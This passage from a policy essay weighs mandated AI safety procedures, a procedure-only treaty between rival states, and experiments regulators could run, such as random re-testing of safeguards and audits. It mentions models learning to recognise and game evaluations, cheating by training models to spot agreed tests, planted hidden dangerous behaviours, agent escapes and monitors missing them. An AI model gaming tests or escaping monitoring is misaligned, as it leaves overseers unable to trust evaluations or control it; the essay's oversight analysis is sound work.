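Checking reduces expected harm by 13.5% if the procedure is 90% likely to work, and by 3% if it is 20% likely to work. The same inspectors would achieve more than four times as much by checking the better procedure, and they might achieve more still by finding out whether the doubtful one works.

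A regulator cannot test a procedure that nobody follows, which is the usual objection, but only the developers or teams in the test need to follow it reliably. Outside such tests, an inspector who has a week with a developer should spend most of it trying to break the safeguards rather than confirming that someone signed the risk assessment.

Requiring unvalidated procedures could also help show which safeguards work, because developers would have to record their tests, failures and changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers have little access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. Learning which safeguards work is the best reason to mandate these procedures, but it takes more than current laws require. Someone outside the company must be able to use the records, developers must describe their tests in a common format, and the government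 must be willing to drop a procedure that fails.

A developer that expects a fine for every problem it records has a reason to look less hard for problems. A regulator could reduce that incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than problems reported honestly. Coglianese and Crum point to aviation as a model, where anyone can anonymously report a pilot's dangerous behaviour to the Federal Aviation Administration.

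### An agreement that can check only procedures

Two states that distrust each other might agree that their developers will follow certain safety procedures, and let inspectors check only whether they did. Each state might accept this more readily than letting a rival examine its best models.

The argument that nothing else is practicable is at its strongest here. Countries can suffer harm from models built abroad, and a limited agreement may be the only kind that both sides will sign. But full compliance would tell each state little about its safety. If a procedure has a 20% chance of working and would halve the risk, knowing that the other side follows it faithfully reduces the expected risk from that side by only

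0.20 × 50% = 10%.

An agreement would do harm if either government relaxed other precautions because it took compliance for safety.

Inspections between rival states are also scarcer than domestic ones, because each visit uses up political goodwill and risks exposing secrets. That strengthens the case for a short list of procedures backed by good evidence. If no procedure has such evidence, the states might do better to start with joint research than with a long checklist that takes years to negotiate.

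An agreement of this kind produces little useful information unless its designers plan for it, because a record that a developer ran a test does not show the result. One solution is to require a procedure that also tests outcomes. For example, the agreement could require each developer to let a neutral team spend 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards, and then to report to both governments how long the team took to succeed. Inspectors would still check only whether the developer followed the procedure, but the reported time would provide some information about the hazard.

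Models that recognise tests could undermine even an agreed testing procedure. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Both states could follow the agreed procedure honestly and still get reassuring results from dangerous models. A state that wanted to cheat could train its models to recognise the agreed test, and an inspector who saw only the procedure would find nothing wrong.

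The agreement would also need to cover more than the leading companies. UK AISI found that the best open models, which anyone can download, perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the agreement left out developers of open models, the capabilities it controlled could become freely available within a year.

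### Tests that governments could run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged it too early to assess how California's law and the European rules affect risk. Governments can prepare for that assessment now, because several useful comparisons require data from before a rule takes effect.

#### Thresholds and start dates

Researchers could compare developers just above a legal threshold with those just below it. California's main duties, for instance, begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company with $520 million may otherwise resemble one with $480 million. But few frontier developers have revenue near $500 million. Companies may also stay below a threshold on purpose, as chemical sites can, so researchers should first check whether an unusual number fall just short of it.

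Europe's start dates are more promising for research because the duties for high-risk AI begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For those eight months, researchers could use the later group as a comparison for the earlier one. They would need to start measuring an outcome that applies to both groups, such as how often the systems make serious errors, well before December 2027. The comparison could still mislead if the groups were already on different trends or if companies prepared for the rules early.

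#### Independent re-testing

A regulator could pick a random sample of the safeguards that developers describe and have an outside team try to defeat them. AISI already measures how much expert time it takes to defeat safeguards. Comparing the results with the developers' claims would show how far to trust them. Over time, it would also show whether developers that follow their procedures more closely have safeguards that take longer to defeat.

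Researchers could test the procedures more directly by training a model to have a hidden dangerous behaviour and giving copies to 40 teams. A randomly chosen half would follow the mandated evaluation procedure, while the rest would work as they like. If 15 of the 20 teams using the procedure find the behaviour and only 8 of the others do, the procedure probably helps. Random assignment matters because a team's members, instructions and tools can all affect what it finds. The experiment would not show whether the procedure helps teams find dangerous behaviours that arise naturally, but the regulator could repeat it with behaviours that developers have discovered in real models.

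#### Randomly assigned auditors

Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028 and let developers choose their auditors. The state could instead assign auditors at random to some developers, as the Gujarat trial did with polluting plants. But that trial had 473 plants, while six developers can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if every developer with an assigned auditor did better than every other developer, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that happening by luck. With four developers, the chance would be 1 in 6.

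The state could get round this by randomising parts of audits instead of whole companies. Each developer's chosen auditor would check everything, and a second auditor, paid from a central fund, would repeat ten randomly chosen checks at each company. Six companies would provide 60 comparisons a year. Checks at the same company are not fully independent, so these would give less evidence than 60 independent comparisons, but systematic leniency would still soon become visible. This would test whether auditors are honest and competent, but not whether the procedures they audit reduce risk.

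#### Common incident reporting

Coglianese and Crum suggest a mandatory central system for reporting AI incidents, which would go further than the private collections that exist now. To compare developers, the system would need a single definition of an incident that includes near misses, and a measure of how much each developer uses its models. Suppose one company reports 40 escapes by agents in a million hours of use and another reports 10 in 100,000 hours. The second company reports fewer escapes, but its rate is 100 per million hours, two and a half times that of the first.

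It would also need an estimate of how many incidents developers miss. A regulator could stage 20 escapes at each company without warning the staff who monitor the agents. If the second company's staff notice 8 of the 20, they catch about 40%, and their 10 recorded escapes suggest a true number nearer to

10 ÷ 0.40 = 25.

Regulators would have to repeat this check, because detection may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. If monitors start to miss more escapes, reported incidents will fall, and a rule that has achieved nothing will appear to be working.
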